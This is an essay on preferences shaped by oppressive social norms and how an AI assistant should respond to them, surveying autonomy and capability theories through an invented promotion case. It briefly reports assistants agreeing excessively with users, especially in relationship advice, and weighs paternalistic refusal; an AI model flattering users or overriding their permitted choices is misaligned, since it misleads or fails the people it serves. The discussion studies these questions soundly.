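# Preferences shaped by oppressive norms, and how an AI should treat them

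## Why socially shaped preferences are a problem for an AI that serves people

People learn much of what they want from the society around them, and some of what they learn to want is bad for them. A girl who grows up where few women hold senior jobs may never want one. Philosophers and economists have argued since at least the 1980s about how much weight such preferences deserve. Companies that build AI assistants now face the same question, because they usually aim to make an assistant do what its user wants.

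Suppose an employer offers a woman a promotion that would pay her more than her husband earns. She asks an AI assistant to help her write a polite message declining it, saying that a wife should not earn more than her husband. The assistant could write the message. It could refuse because it judges the reason sexist and the choice bad for her. Or it could, for example, ask whether her husband has said anything about the offer and whether she is likely to get another, tell her what the raise would be worth over ten years, and then write whatever she decides on.

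The case is invented, but people do bring such decisions to AI systems. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of a million sampled conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, users sought advice on what to do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 26% concerned work and 12% concerned relationships; the promotion case involves both. The norm behind the request is not rare either. In Ipsos' *International Women's Day 2026* (2026), a survey of 23,268 adults in 29 countries, 27% agreed that it causes problems in a marriage if the wife earns more, and 42% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 9% in the Netherlands to 54% in India. Not everyone who agrees necessarily holds the norm, since someone who thinks it foolish may still have noticed that some husbands mind.

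### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", as when someone prefers tea to coffee. People reveal preferences in what they choose and state them in what they say. The woman in the promotion case has stated a preference, but it is not obvious which options she is comparing. She may prefer declining to accepting, whatever her husband thinks. Or she may prefer a quiet marriage to a higher salary, and would gladly accept if she thought her husband would be pleased. She would type the same request in either case, but her informed preference, the one she would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, could differ. Learning that her husband would be pleased would change her answer only in the second case.

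A social norm is a shared rule of behaviour that people follow partly because they believe others follow it and expect it of them. Queueing is an example, since few people would keep it up alone. Brushing one's teeth is a common habit but not a norm, because people would do it whatever others did. This definition is the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). Under it, a norm can exist even if hardly anyone believes in it. In one study described in the encyclopedia, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. There is a similar gap in the Ipsos figures, where 24% said that earning money should be mainly the man's job, but 40% thought that most people in their country would expect it to be.

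People can also enforce norms on themselves. According to the older theory of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, children absorb the rules of their community until breaking one brings guilt or shame even when nobody is watching. So the woman may be worried about what her mother-in-law will think, or she may hold the same view herself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), the uses of "ideology" diverge so much that the term may have no conceptual unity. Some writers use it for any worldview, and others only for false beliefs that prop up illegitimate power. The sense that matters for the promotion case is narrower than the first and broader than the second. It is a widely shared set of beliefs and meanings that makes a social arrangement seem natural or justified. For example, the idea that men are born providers makes a rule about who should earn more look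 like a fact about men and women.

An oppressive norm unjustly holds down the members of a group, though philosophers disagree about what makes it unjust. *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a much-discussed example of a college student who does well, has many friends, and still feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. One plausible reading is that she has absorbed the fashion industry's norm that a woman's worth depends on her appearance.

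An adaptive preference is one a person forms in response to limited options. The standard example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides he never wanted them. A more ordinary example is a commuter who cannot afford to live near work and comes to like the drive. Some authors apply the term only when the adjustment is unconscious, or only when it is bad for the person, which might exclude the commuter.

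An alignment target is whatever an AI system is meant to conform to. If a tired driver tells a navigation system to find the fastest route, a system aligned with instructions will give it, while one aligned with the driver's interests might add a rest stop.

### Why social origin cannot be the test

Society shapes nearly all preferences, so social origin alone is a poor reason to discount the woman's. Children pick up a language, a taste for certain foods and a football team from the people around them, and adults rarely regard any of these as foreign to themselves. Setman and Kelly (2020) describe an early human tendency to identify, adopt and enforce local norms, down to how close to stand to someone while talking.

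The test would also disqualify the opposite preference. If the woman wanted the promotion, that wish would have a social history too, in a school that praised ambition or an office where people judge one another by job title. A feminist's wish to uphold a norm of equality is just as social in origin as a traditionalist's wish to uphold a norm that men should be the breadwinners. Anyone who wants to discount one and keep the other needs a reason other than social origin.

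An assistant cannot resolve this by deferring to whatever norm prevails locally. If it did, it might help the woman decline in a country where most people share her view and argue with her in a country where few do. In either country it would side with the majority against anyone who wanted something else. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which presents a method for generating cultural norms to guide a model's advice, warns that a culturally recognised practice can conflict with a person's preferences or perpetuate discrimination. It recommends presenting such norms as expectations that hold in some contexts and letting users contest them.

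So some standard has to separate acceptable social influence from the rest. Philosophers have looked for it in how a person came to have the preference, how the preference affects that person, and whether the norm itself is just.

### How the question reached AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act according to human values or wishes. Much of it relies on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. Engineers fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, then train the assistant to give answers the model scores highly. Other methods infer what people want from what they do.

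In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked what AI should be aligned with: literal instructions, preferences, interests or moral values. He found three faults in revealed preferences: people sometimes prefer things that harm them, they have preferences about how other people should live, and their preferences adapt to their circumstances. As the economist Amartya Sen observed, people who have had little opportunity may reconcile themselves to having little. An AI that responded to preferences alone could therefore act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination". For example, a career tool that learns that women in some region seldom apply for senior posts could show them fewer of those posts, because that is what they appear to want.

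Gabriel argues that better information only partly solves the problem, because a fully informed and logical person can still have any goal, including a self-harming one. Of the two women above, facts about the husband help the one who fears a quarrel but not the one who believes in the norm.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes the point further. Its argument is easiest to see in a common model of human choice, Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]). U measures how much the person values the outcome, E averages over possible outcomes, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Two women might each turn down nine in ten chances to out-earn their husbands, one because she dislikes managing people and the other because she thinks wives should earn less. For both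 of them the formula gives β × (expected value of declining − expected value of accepting) = ln 9, or about 2.2, because it has a term for random error but none for the reason behind a choice.

Some models let a person's utility depend on other people's preferences or on the norms around them, so they could register that a norm influences one woman and not another. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors regard this as progress but not a solution, because such a model would still treat the resulting preference as the one to satisfy and would give no way to judge whether the norm's influence is appropriate. They raise a similar problem for preferences that adapt to an oppressive environment. When someone changes their mind after learning a fact, the later preference is in a sense better informed, but this isn't true of adaptation, so the rule "use the informed preference" doesn't settle which preference an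 AI should follow. They instead propose aligning an assistant with agreed standards for its role.

This argument seems right about what preference models leave out, but it is less clear that it applies to current assistants. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves note, the people who compare answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, and do not report what they want for their own lives. Adapted preferences would therefore have to enter training through raters' views of what is helpful. The original worry applies more strongly to an assistant that remembers its user and adjusts to them over months.

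An assistant is itself one of the influences on what its user wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, a system that respects people's agency looks the same as one that gets their agreement by changing what they want. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) have the reverse worry, that an assistant that keeps acting on an outdated picture of its user will hold back a change the user would otherwise have made.

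### Two opposite errors

An assistant can go wrong by serving the oppression. It writes the message, writes it well, and perhaps adds that putting family first is admirable. In the extreme case, it would suit the philosopher Thomas Hill's imagined "Deferential Wife", who devotes herself to her husband's wishes, tends not to form interests of her own, and counts them as less important when she does. It would help her plan the move to the city where he has found a better job without ever mentioning the friends she is leaving. There is some evidence that assistants lean this way. Anthropic checked its advice conversations for excessive agreement with the user and found it in 9% overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The company reports that the rate for relationships was half as high in a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. Agreeing too readily with a user's account of a quarrel is a different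 fault from going along with an oppressive norm, but the same habit could produce both.

The other error is to override the person, on the assumption that a woman who follows such a norm cannot have thought about it. The philosopher Uma Narayan warns against treating women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy", and describes a community of Sufi Pirzadi women in India who live in partial seclusion. They know that it deprives them of education and freedom of movement, but they also name benefits, including standing among other Muslim women. The woman with the promotion may have weighed similar gains and losses in her marriage, with better information than any assistant has.

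Whether a choice is autonomous matters because people commonly think that others should not interfere with a choice that is truly someone's own. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, discusses David Enoch's proposal that choices lose this usual protection if they fail a test of autonomy. Serene Khader, in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), sees a danger in views that make autonomy depend on living under decent social conditions. Oppressed people do not live under such conditions, so these views would give them the least protection against interference.

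Some interference may still count as help. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) allows for justified paternalism when, among other conditions, a person's choice is not well informed or considered and there is no way to inform them in time. It adds that such cases are probably rare and that nothing in the argument means AI systems should be designed to act paternalistically. The promotion case does not meet the condition about time, because the woman is typing to the assistant and it can inform her in its reply.

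Asking and informing is therefore probably the best of the three replies. A refusal achieves little when she can write the message herself in two minutes. An unwelcome question takes her only a few seconds to answer, and a declined promotion may not be offered again. But the assistant still needs a standard for when to ask. It becomes a nuisance if it questions everyone who turns down a promotion, and if it questions only women who mention their husbands' pay, somebody has already decided that this norm is suspect and that a wish for shorter hours is not. The choice of facts matters too, since a ten-year salary figure would encourage her to accept the promotion, while a story about a strained marriage would encourage her to decline it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) identifies the balance between users' short-term wishes and their long-term well-being as one of the most important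 open questions in the field.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Philosophers argue about the standard itself by testing proposals on cases. A proposal needs further defense if it would have us condemn the football fan's preferences, or accept the Deferential Wife's without further scrutiny. This method can expose a bad standard, but it cannot show how many real people resemble the cases.

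Surveys can help show whether people hold a norm themselves or only think that others do. In field experiments, researchers change the information or options people have and see whether their preferences change. If a woman drops an objection after learning what her neighbours really think, the objection rested at least partly on a mistake about their views. If she keeps it, the experiment doesn't show whether the norm is unjust, and neither does counting the norm's supporters.

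Formal models of people and their assistants show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how quickly an assistant must update its beliefs about a user to avoid holding them back, but real users may not behave as the models assume. Tests of AI systems are more direct. *Whose Norms?* (2026) set cultural norms against personal preferences and recorded which one each AI system followed. A test like this can identify a system that always follows the norm or always follows the user's preference, but we can call either result a failure only if we already have a view about which one the system should have followed.

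## Judging a preference by how it was formed

Autonomous people govern themselves by motives and values that are their own. To explain what makes a preference someone's own, most philosophers have looked either at its history or at the person's current attitude towards it. No proposal handles every case that critics have raised against it.

### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster brought the fable of the fox who calls grapes sour when he can't reach them into the debate with *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016). Elster used it to criticize utilitarianism, the theory that we should satisfy people's wants as far as we can. If all the grapes go to someone else, a utilitarian will conclude that the fox has lost nothing, since he thought them sour anyway. But he thought them sour only because he was sure he would never get any, so his preference is a poor justification for leaving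 him out.

Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. He thinks it works unconsciously, "behind the back" of the person, to relieve the discomfort of wanting what they can't have. He distinguishes it from learning and from character planning. A fox who learned by tasting a grape that he disliked it would also stop wanting grapes, but he could say why. In character planning, someone sees what is out of reach and deliberately shapes her wants to fit. Elster sees no threat to autonomy when, for example, a dancer with a ruined knee sets out to become interested in choreography.

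The promotion case doesn't fit this picture well, because the woman has been offered the promotion and could take it. If she did adapt, she probably did so years earlier, when no wife she knew earned more than her husband, and the preference has outlasted those conditions.

Elster also had trouble defining the autonomy that the fox lacks. In the book's opening chapter, *Rationality*, he says that a belief is rational in a substantive sense when it rests on the available evidence. He finds a rational desire harder to define, and proposes that autonomy is for desires what judgment is for beliefs, but this still leaves autonomy to be defined. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, goes through several definitions that Elster considers and rejects, including one that counts desires as autonomous if a person has "deliberately chosen, acquired or modified" them. Elster ends up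 treating autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning whatever is left once we remove the desires shaped by a short list of bad mechanisms. Colburn objects that this is circular, since we need some idea of autonomy to know which mechanisms belong on the list.

Elster also doesn't find a stable line between adaptation and character planning. At one point he calls adaptation a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. At another he stresses that adaptation is unconscious, but so is getting hungry, and that doesn't make a wish for dinner suspect. He also suggests that drives shape adaptive preferences, while preferences about one's own preferences guide planning. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband hates washing the dishes, but wishes she were a wife who didn't mind. If that wish leads her to stop minding, Elster would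 have to call the change character planning, although her wish to be obedient is surely more suspect than her dislike of the dishes.

Colburn himself proposes that the trouble lies in covert influence. An influence is covert when it explains a commitment only as long as the person doesn't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame pictures of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. A viewer who learns about the pictures may drop the desire or find another reason to want ice cream, but the pictures can no longer be the whole explanation of a desire she sincerely holds. Likewise, the fox couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because the trellis was too high. Hunger is different, because a person who learns why she is hungry is still hungry for the same reason.

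This is a better account of the fox than Elster's, but it misses many oppressive norms because families and churches teach them openly. The woman with the promotion may say that her mother taught her a wife should earn less, and still believe it for that very reason. Colburn offers freedom from covert influence only as a necessary condition of deciding for oneself, so someone who meets it may still fail to do so.

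In *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), Tore Sandven argues against Elster that fitting one's desires to what one can achieve need not conflict with autonomy. Dale Dorsey doubts that adaptation is ever what is wrong with a preference.

### Procedural accounts and the Deferential Wife

On a procedural account, a preference is autonomous if the person has reflected on it in the right way, or would endorse it if she did, whatever the preference is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why many feminists found this attractive. Older ideals of autonomy seemed to favour the self-made man who needs nobody, but on a procedural account, a wish to spend one's life caring for a family can be as autonomous as a wish to live alone. The account also allows that people can govern themselves and still be wrong.

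The best-known version comes from Harry Frankfurt. People have desires about their desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't. For Frankfurt, a desire is the person's own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly at this higher level. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, this means she commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to go on deliberating. By this test, a smoker's craving is her own if she is perfectly happy to be a smoker, but not if she wishes the craving away.

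Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is a problem for this account. She doesn't defer to her husband in exchange for his deference on other matters, and, as the philosopher Andrea Westlund points out, she is remarkable for having no mixed feelings. She therefore passes Frankfurt's test easily. A wife who defers just as much but sometimes wonders why does worse on the test, although she seems to be the one who reflects on her deference. Edwina Barvosa-Carter raises a related objection, using the example of people of mixed race who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. They may never become wholehearted, and it would be strange to conclude that their decisions aren't their own.

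Frankfurt considers only how a person's desires fit together now, so a desire implanted by a hypnotist can also qualify as the person's own. If the hypnotist plants both a desire and a wholehearted endorsement of it, the desire meets all of Frankfurt's conditions, yet it seems to be the hypnotist's. The account also faces a regress problem, because if a desire needs backing from a higher one, it is fair to ask what backs the higher one. Frankfurt replies that stopping where one has no remaining doubts isn't arbitrary. That may be true of a person who has examined her doubts, but it is less convincing for someone whose upbringing kept them from arising.

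John Christman tries to deal with the hypnotist by considering how a desire was formed. In a 1991 version of his account, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended. By 2009 he was testing for alienation instead. If she would judge the desire negatively, or react to it with a negative emotion, after reflecting critically on how she came to have it, she is alienated from it and it isn't authentically hers. Christman also requires that she be competent at this kind of reflection. Someone who learned that a hypnotist had given her a desire would presumably be appalled by it, so the desire would fail the test, which is the right result.

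The change of wording can affect whether a desire passes the test. For example, a pianist may love to play even though her father once locked her in a room to practise. She resisted at the time, which counts against her desire under the older test. Under the newer one, her desire can still pass if she hates what her father did but does not reject her love of the piano.

Paul Benson objects that the older test fails for the college student with the wrong "look", his example above, because she has absorbed the norms so deeply. If someone showed her how magazines and classmates taught her to tie her worth to her appearance, she still wouldn't resist the process, because she would be judging it by the values it gave her. She might say that looks do matter and that she is glad she learned this early. The newer test has the same weakness, because it depends on a person having some value or feeling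 that the norm hasn't shaped, and this is less likely the more thorough the socialisation.

Friedman's own test is reflective endorsement, which means that an agent is autonomous when she acts on wants she has endorsed on reflection. This reflection need not be conscious or deliberate, and emotions can be part of it. Friedman applies the test to a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Under threat, a person's choices are a less reliable guide to what she cares about, but Friedman thinks they can still reflect it. If the religious norm is among the woman's deepest concerns, her choice to stay is autonomous. Friedman adds that the woman may knowingly risk her future autonomy for something she values more.

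Such a woman passes a threshold for autonomy, but Friedman thinks she is less autonomous than women who reject "autonomy-devaluing norms". It isn't obvious how a theory that ignores the content of preferences can say this. If two women reflect equally well and one endorses obedience, they differ only in what they endorsed. Friedman could answer that a life of obedience gives a person less practice at reflecting, but that is a prediction about her future, so it doesn't show that the choice she has just made is less autonomous.

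Diana Meyers understands autonomy as skill at discovering one's own feelings and wants, deciding what sort of person to be, and acting on the result. In her view, a person's authentic self is whatever emerges as they use these skills. She argues that Western girls learn to be emotionally perceptive, which helps with self-discovery, but get less help with defining and directing themselves, and that the reverse is likely true of boys. She also separates skill at particular decisions from skill at large ones, such as whether to have a career or children. In the promotion case, a woman may run a department's budget with confidence but never have asked herself how far she would like to rise.

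Meyers's account has a practical side that the others lack, because skills can improve. She describes education programmes about female genital cutting that asked women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, or to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their customs. The women drew their own conclusions. But Meyers thinks a person can't exercise these skills without self-respect, and critics have asked whether her account is still neutral about values.

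Westlund holds that an autonomous person is disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. On this view, if two fundamentalist women both accept a subordinate place, the one who listens to critics and responds is autonomous, even if they never persuade her. The one who isn't prepared to engage with them lacks autonomy in this respect. The Deferential Wife will probably fail this test too, because the reasons she gives will be her husband's. The test therefore seems to improve on wholeheartedness, under which her lack of doubt counted in her favor. But Benson's student may do very well in an argument about beauty standards, since people who have fully accepted a norm are often confident in defending it.

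### Asking for more than reflection

One response to the student requires that a person be able to recognise better values than the ones she learned. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up admiring his father and wanting to be like him. JoJo acts on desires he endorses, and would probably pass any test that requires only endorsement. Wolf says he is still not free, because his upbringing destroyed his capacity to tell right from wrong. She requires only the capacity, so a person who knows that something is wrong and does it anyway can still be autonomous.

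This explains what is odd about JoJo, but it assumes that there are objective moral reasons that he fails to see. It may also explain only why we hesitate to blame him, and his cruelty could still be his own even if he isn't to blame for it. Benson came to share this worry about conflating autonomy with responsibility, and revised an early account of his that resembled Wolf's.

Benson avoided objective morality in that early account. He required a person to know the standards that apply to what she does, appreciate them, and use them in weighing her options. Those standards come from her family, friends, workplace and neighbourhood, and the student learned the rules of fashion from the same sources. She applies those rules expertly, so calling her incompetent requires some other set of standards, which Benson's account doesn't supply.

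Another revision adds a condition about how a person regards herself. Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a physician, treats her temperament as a mental illness. She trusts both him and medicine, so she comes to believe that she is unstable. She reasons soundly from what she has been told, and she has good reason to believe it. But she has lost the sense that she is fit to answer for her own conduct, and Benson says she isn't autonomous without it. Carolyn McLeod makes a similar case for self-trust. In her example, Anna miscarries at six weeks and is deeply upset, but people around her treat the loss as hardly worth grieving, and she begins to doubt that she understands her own feelings.

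These accounts are weakly substantive, because they require a certain attitude towards oneself but don't rule out any particular preference. They work well for people who have lost their confidence. The Deferential Wife may be one of them, although Hill's description would also fit a woman who is sure of herself and proud of her household. Natalie Stoljar raises the same difficulty about the student, who may book beauty treatments to raise her sense of self-worth and may think herself competent to explain why.

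Strong substantive accounts rule out certain preferences because of their content. Hill thinks the Deferential Wife makes a moral mistake by failing to treat herself as anyone's moral equal. Susan Babbitt argues that autonomy depends on a person's objective interests. She says the Deferential Wife would still choose deference even with full information, perfect reasoning and a vivid imagination, because being inferior to men is part of who she takes herself to be. She would have to become a different sort of person before she could want anything else. If Babbitt is right, an adviser can't free such a woman from her deference by telling her more facts. The usual objection is that this confuses governing oneself with choosing correctly, since a man who gambles away his savings may be making a terrible choice that is still entirely his own.

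Marina Oshana instead judges autonomy by a person's circumstances. She holds that autonomous people have actual power and authority over the important matters in their lives, so the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". If two women accepted the role of submissive housewife through the same reasoning, the one whose society lets her leave would be more autonomous. A released prisoner who longs to return to prison is still autonomous on this view. Oshana's hardest case is a woman under the Taliban who is not allowed to support herself, travel without a male relative or decide on her daughters' schooling. Oshana says that even if the woman approves of all this, she controls too little of her life to be autonomous.

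Oshana describes a condition of a whole life, so her account doesn't directly settle whether a particular preference is someone's own. The woman in Afghanistan might have tastes, friendships and beliefs that are as much her own as anyone else's are. Meyers adds that some people thrive on defying the rules around them, and it seems wrong to say that a dissident lacks autonomy because her government is cruel.

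### The Pirzadi women and the charge of paternalism

Uma Narayan's example of the Pirzadi women shows a drawback of the repairs. The women associate veiling with modesty and social standing, and they also have a financial reason to veil. Serene Khader's *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* describes them as depending partly on income from a shrine whose appeal rests on their visible purity. An outsider who persuaded them to stop veiling might reduce their income without making them any freer.

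Narayan therefore sets a very low standard for autonomy. A choice counts as autonomous if the person is a normal adult, has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment, and is not under outright coercion. Most of the people in the disputed cases meet this standard, including the Deferential Wife. Narayan is concerned with what a state may do to its citizens, and a low standard suits that purpose because a government that must show impairment before it interferes will interfere less. The standard is less useful to a friend who is worried about the Deferential Wife and has no power to coerce her, because it doesn't help the friend identify what might be wrong.

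Khader criticizes only the substantive accounts that, like Oshana's, make decent social conditions part of what autonomy is. Because feminists' intuitions conflict, she judges these accounts by whether they serve the purposes for which feminists want a concept of autonomy. Those purposes include giving oppressed people an ideal to live by and protecting them from interference.

Khader argues that accounts of autonomy give bad advice when they are used as an ideal. Lydia, a woman of colour and an attorney, straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and keeps her disagreements indirect, because colleagues and clients then think she is competent and give her better cases. If autonomy means taking up the opportunities her society values, an autonomous Lydia would go on straightening her hair, which helps keep the expectation in place for other women. If it means living as an equal would in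 a just society, she should stop managing her colleagues' prejudices, and she will probably lose the good cases. Neither definition reflects the fact that, given her options, she has to choose between her own welfare and her group's.

Khader argues that these accounts also weaken oppressed people's protection against interference, and so leave them less entitled to run their own lives than their oppressors. On these accounts, autonomy may even become a reason for coercion. Clare Chambers has argued for a ban on breast implants, and if autonomy includes freedom from pressure to have large breasts, a ban could count as giving women autonomy. Finally, such accounts hide losses. If a reform takes away a beauty routine that Lydia has come to enjoy, a theorist can tell her that her new opportunities have made her more autonomous and overlook that she has also lost something she cared about.

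In defense, Oshana says that unjust conditions reduce people's autonomy and that philosophers who point this out do no harm. Khader replies that concepts affect how people act, and that we have some choice about which to adopt. Stoljar says that her view calls only for giving people opportunities, not for forcing anyone to use them. Khader answers that some opportunities are easiest to create by force, as with the implants. Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into having real opportunities, having the skills to govern oneself, and regarding oneself as entitled to do so. On her account, a reformer can add opportunities without pretending that they replace self-government. Khader grants that this keeps the two separate, but says Mackenzie still has to explain why self-government should take priority when they conflict. Khader would rather keep the word "autonomy" for what goes on in a person's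 deliberation. We can then say that Lydia's employer harms her by restricting her options, without saying that she can't think for herself.

Khader's argument is strongest on this last point, because it shows that we can condemn the injustice without using the disputed concept. Her claim about consequences needs more evidence than she gives. She quotes a volume on autonomy in plural societies, whose editors report that some people infer from these theories that women's "illiberal" choices deserve no respect. She also cites Narayan's observation that supporters of coercive policies on veiling often reason this way. Neither shows that governments would interfere less if philosophers changed their definitions. And people who think the woman under the Taliban lacks autonomy will not change their minds just because that view can be misused. Khader accepts that political effects aren't decisive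 on their own.

Most replies since then have tried to separate judging that someone lacks autonomy from disrespecting her. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, Daventry (2021) and Stoljar (2024) both argue that the judgment is not disrespectful in itself. That seems right, since a doctor may see that a patient is refusing an injection because of a phobia she wishes she didn't have, and still have no right to inject her. But the doctor's reason for holding back is then something other than the patient's autonomy, such as her right over her body. To answer Khader, a defender of Oshana has to give a similar reason for not overriding the choices of oppressed people.

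*Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, a more recent paper on "willing slaves" and deferential housewives, returns to content-neutral conditions and applies them to a person's past, present and future. It argues that this can expose the effects of oppressive socialisation without prohibiting any preference, and that deference can be compatible with autonomy. Considering the future helps distinguish a woman who defers to her husband this year and can reconsider next year from one who is giving up the means to reconsider. It is less clear whether this helps with the student, since the only thing stopping her from reconsidering is that she doesn't want to.

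Marway, in *How Progressive are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy?*, thinks that multidimensional accounts such as Mackenzie's are an advance because they allow for degrees of autonomy. She warns that they may still raise problems for women in the Global South, and proposes amendments to meet the concerns of transnational feminists. Enoch argues instead that adaptive preferences have an autonomy deficit when injustice has causally shaped them. The fox's preference would then have no such deficit, because he is merely too short to reach the grapes, and the argument about the Pirzadi women would depend on whether their seclusion is unjust. Lee, in the 2023 review *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, finds the disputes among these theorists unresolved but still sees value in the relational approach.

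### Two tests on the promotion case

We can see the disagreement's practical effects by applying Christman's test of non-alienation and Hill's requirement of equal self-respect to the two women who might send the assistant the same request.

One woman wants to earn less than her husband because she believes a wife should. She learned this norm from her mother and at church, knows that she did, and feels grateful when she thinks about it. Her preference is authentically hers on Christman's test but probably not on Hill's, if wanting to earn less than her husband because she is his wife amounts to ranking herself below him. She may deny that it does, and say that husbands and wives have different duties and equal worth. No amount of information about her psychology will settle whether she is right, because that depends on the norm itself.

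The other woman thinks the norm is silly and wants a quiet marriage. When she was a child, her father sulked for weeks whenever her mother got a raise, and she has dreaded such silences ever since. If she thought about where the dread came from, she would be angry that it still controls her life. She fails Christman's test because she is alienated from the desire she is about to act on. But she can pass Hill's, because she considers herself her husband's equal and is trading some salary for some peace. Hill's description of the Deferential Wife excludes deference that is part of a trade.

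| | Christman: would she be alienated from the preference if she reflected on its history? | Hill: does she treat herself as a moral equal? |
|---|---|---|
| She believes in the norm | No, so the preference is her own | Probably not, so it is not autonomous |
| She fears a quarrel | Yes, so the preference is not her own | Yes, so it can be autonomous |

An assistant built on Hill's standard would therefore question the believer, who is likely to find the question insulting, and not the other woman, who might have welcomed it. It might also judge by the wording of the request, since a sentence about what wives should earn looks like evidence of low self-respect. Wording is easy to check but can easily mislead here, because both women wrote the same sentence.

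Christman's test depends on a history that only the woman knows, so she has to apply it herself. An assistant can help by asking how she feels about the idea that a wife should earn less. The woman who fears a quarrel might stop and reconsider. The woman who believes it would say that she is comfortable with it, and the assistant would write the message. But she may be like Benson's student, and would give that answer however she had acquired the norm. A designer who uses this test has to accept some such cases to avoid overriding people who mean what they say.

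Oshana would ask about facts that neither test covers, such as whether the woman has her own bank account and what happens when she says no to her husband. Those facts can matter more than where her beliefs came from. If he has threatened her, the assistant should help her with the threat without first settling on a theory of autonomy.

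## Judging a preference by what it does to the person

A friend who worries about the Deferential Wife may care more about whether her deference is good for her than about whether it is her own. Economists and philosophers who study severe poverty have mostly shared that concern. They look at whether a person is well fed, safe, educated and able to run her own life, and they distrust a preference that would leave her without these things.

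### Sen on small desires

Amartya Sen objects to measuring people's welfare by how far they get what they want, because their sense of what is possible affects what they "dare to desire". LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his example of someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter but still scores high on this measure because he has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies".

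A measure of satisfaction becomes unfair when someone uses it to divide resources. Suppose a health department can open one clinic and wants to remove as much dissatisfaction as possible. A village that has never had a doctor will lose to a suburb that is angry about a two-week wait, because the villagers have learned not to expect a doctor and so are less dissatisfied.

Sen's evidence includes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development* that 45.6% of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although Indian widows tend to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. The widows' acceptance of their condition may not explain the whole gap. Nussbaum adds that privileged people who are used to being cared for may complain more when they lose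 that care, which could be true of the widowers. Some widows who felt ill might also not have told a stranger.

Sen looks instead at what people are able to do and be. In his terms, being well nourished is a functioning, and having a real opportunity to be well nourished is a capability. A person who fasts for religious reasons may be as thin as a starving person, but only the one who fasts could choose to eat. Sen has never endorsed a fixed list of the capabilities that matter, and leaves the choice to reflection and public discussion. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, doubts that Sen can avoid perfectionism this way. Nussbaum similarly points out that Sen's examples all involve basic goods, and that he never worries about a short man who gives up his dream of playing professional basketball.

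### Nussbaum's cases and her list

Nussbaum builds her argument around women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were bad, but that women had to put up with such things. She eventually left him and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. At home she did all the housework and supported the children on her wages, while her husband spent his on himself. She didn't protest any of this, because she saw no prospect of changing it.

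Nussbaum distinguishes two things these women could learn: that their situation was bad, and that they had a right to a better one. Vasanti had always known that her situation was bad, so her adaptation was the shallower of the two women's. In Nussbaum's third case, severely malnourished women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh had no reliable clean water and did not consider themselves malnourished. After a government awareness programme, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

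The economist John Harsanyi proposed relying on something like informed preferences, but he also required the person to be in a state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Nussbaum points out that Vasanti was afraid of her husband and Jayamma was used to men controlling the money, and neither seems to be a good state of mind for choosing. But if we require people to be free from fear and used to equality, we are relying on a view about how they ought to live.

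The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out. For him a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly confronts the facts while nobody praises, blames or rewards her. He expected this to remove aversions that people acquire only from their culture, such as an aversion to marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum replies that it might also remove an aversion to cruelty, since an untaught child might lack that aversion too. Brandt also thought that adults who care intensely about their parents' attitudes are making a factual error. By that standard, an assistant could dismiss the believer's respect for her mother's teaching as a factual mistake, even though it is a view about what matters.

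Nussbaum concludes that we need an account of what people are entitled to. Without one, we can't explain why Jayamma's adjustment is regrettable when it is fine for a child to stop wishing she could fly like a bird. Nussbaum's own account is a list of ten central capabilities:

- living a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault
- using one's senses, imagination and thought
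- emotional attachment
- practical reason, meaning the ability to form and examine a plan for one's life
- living with others as an equal in dignity
- concern for animals and nature
- play
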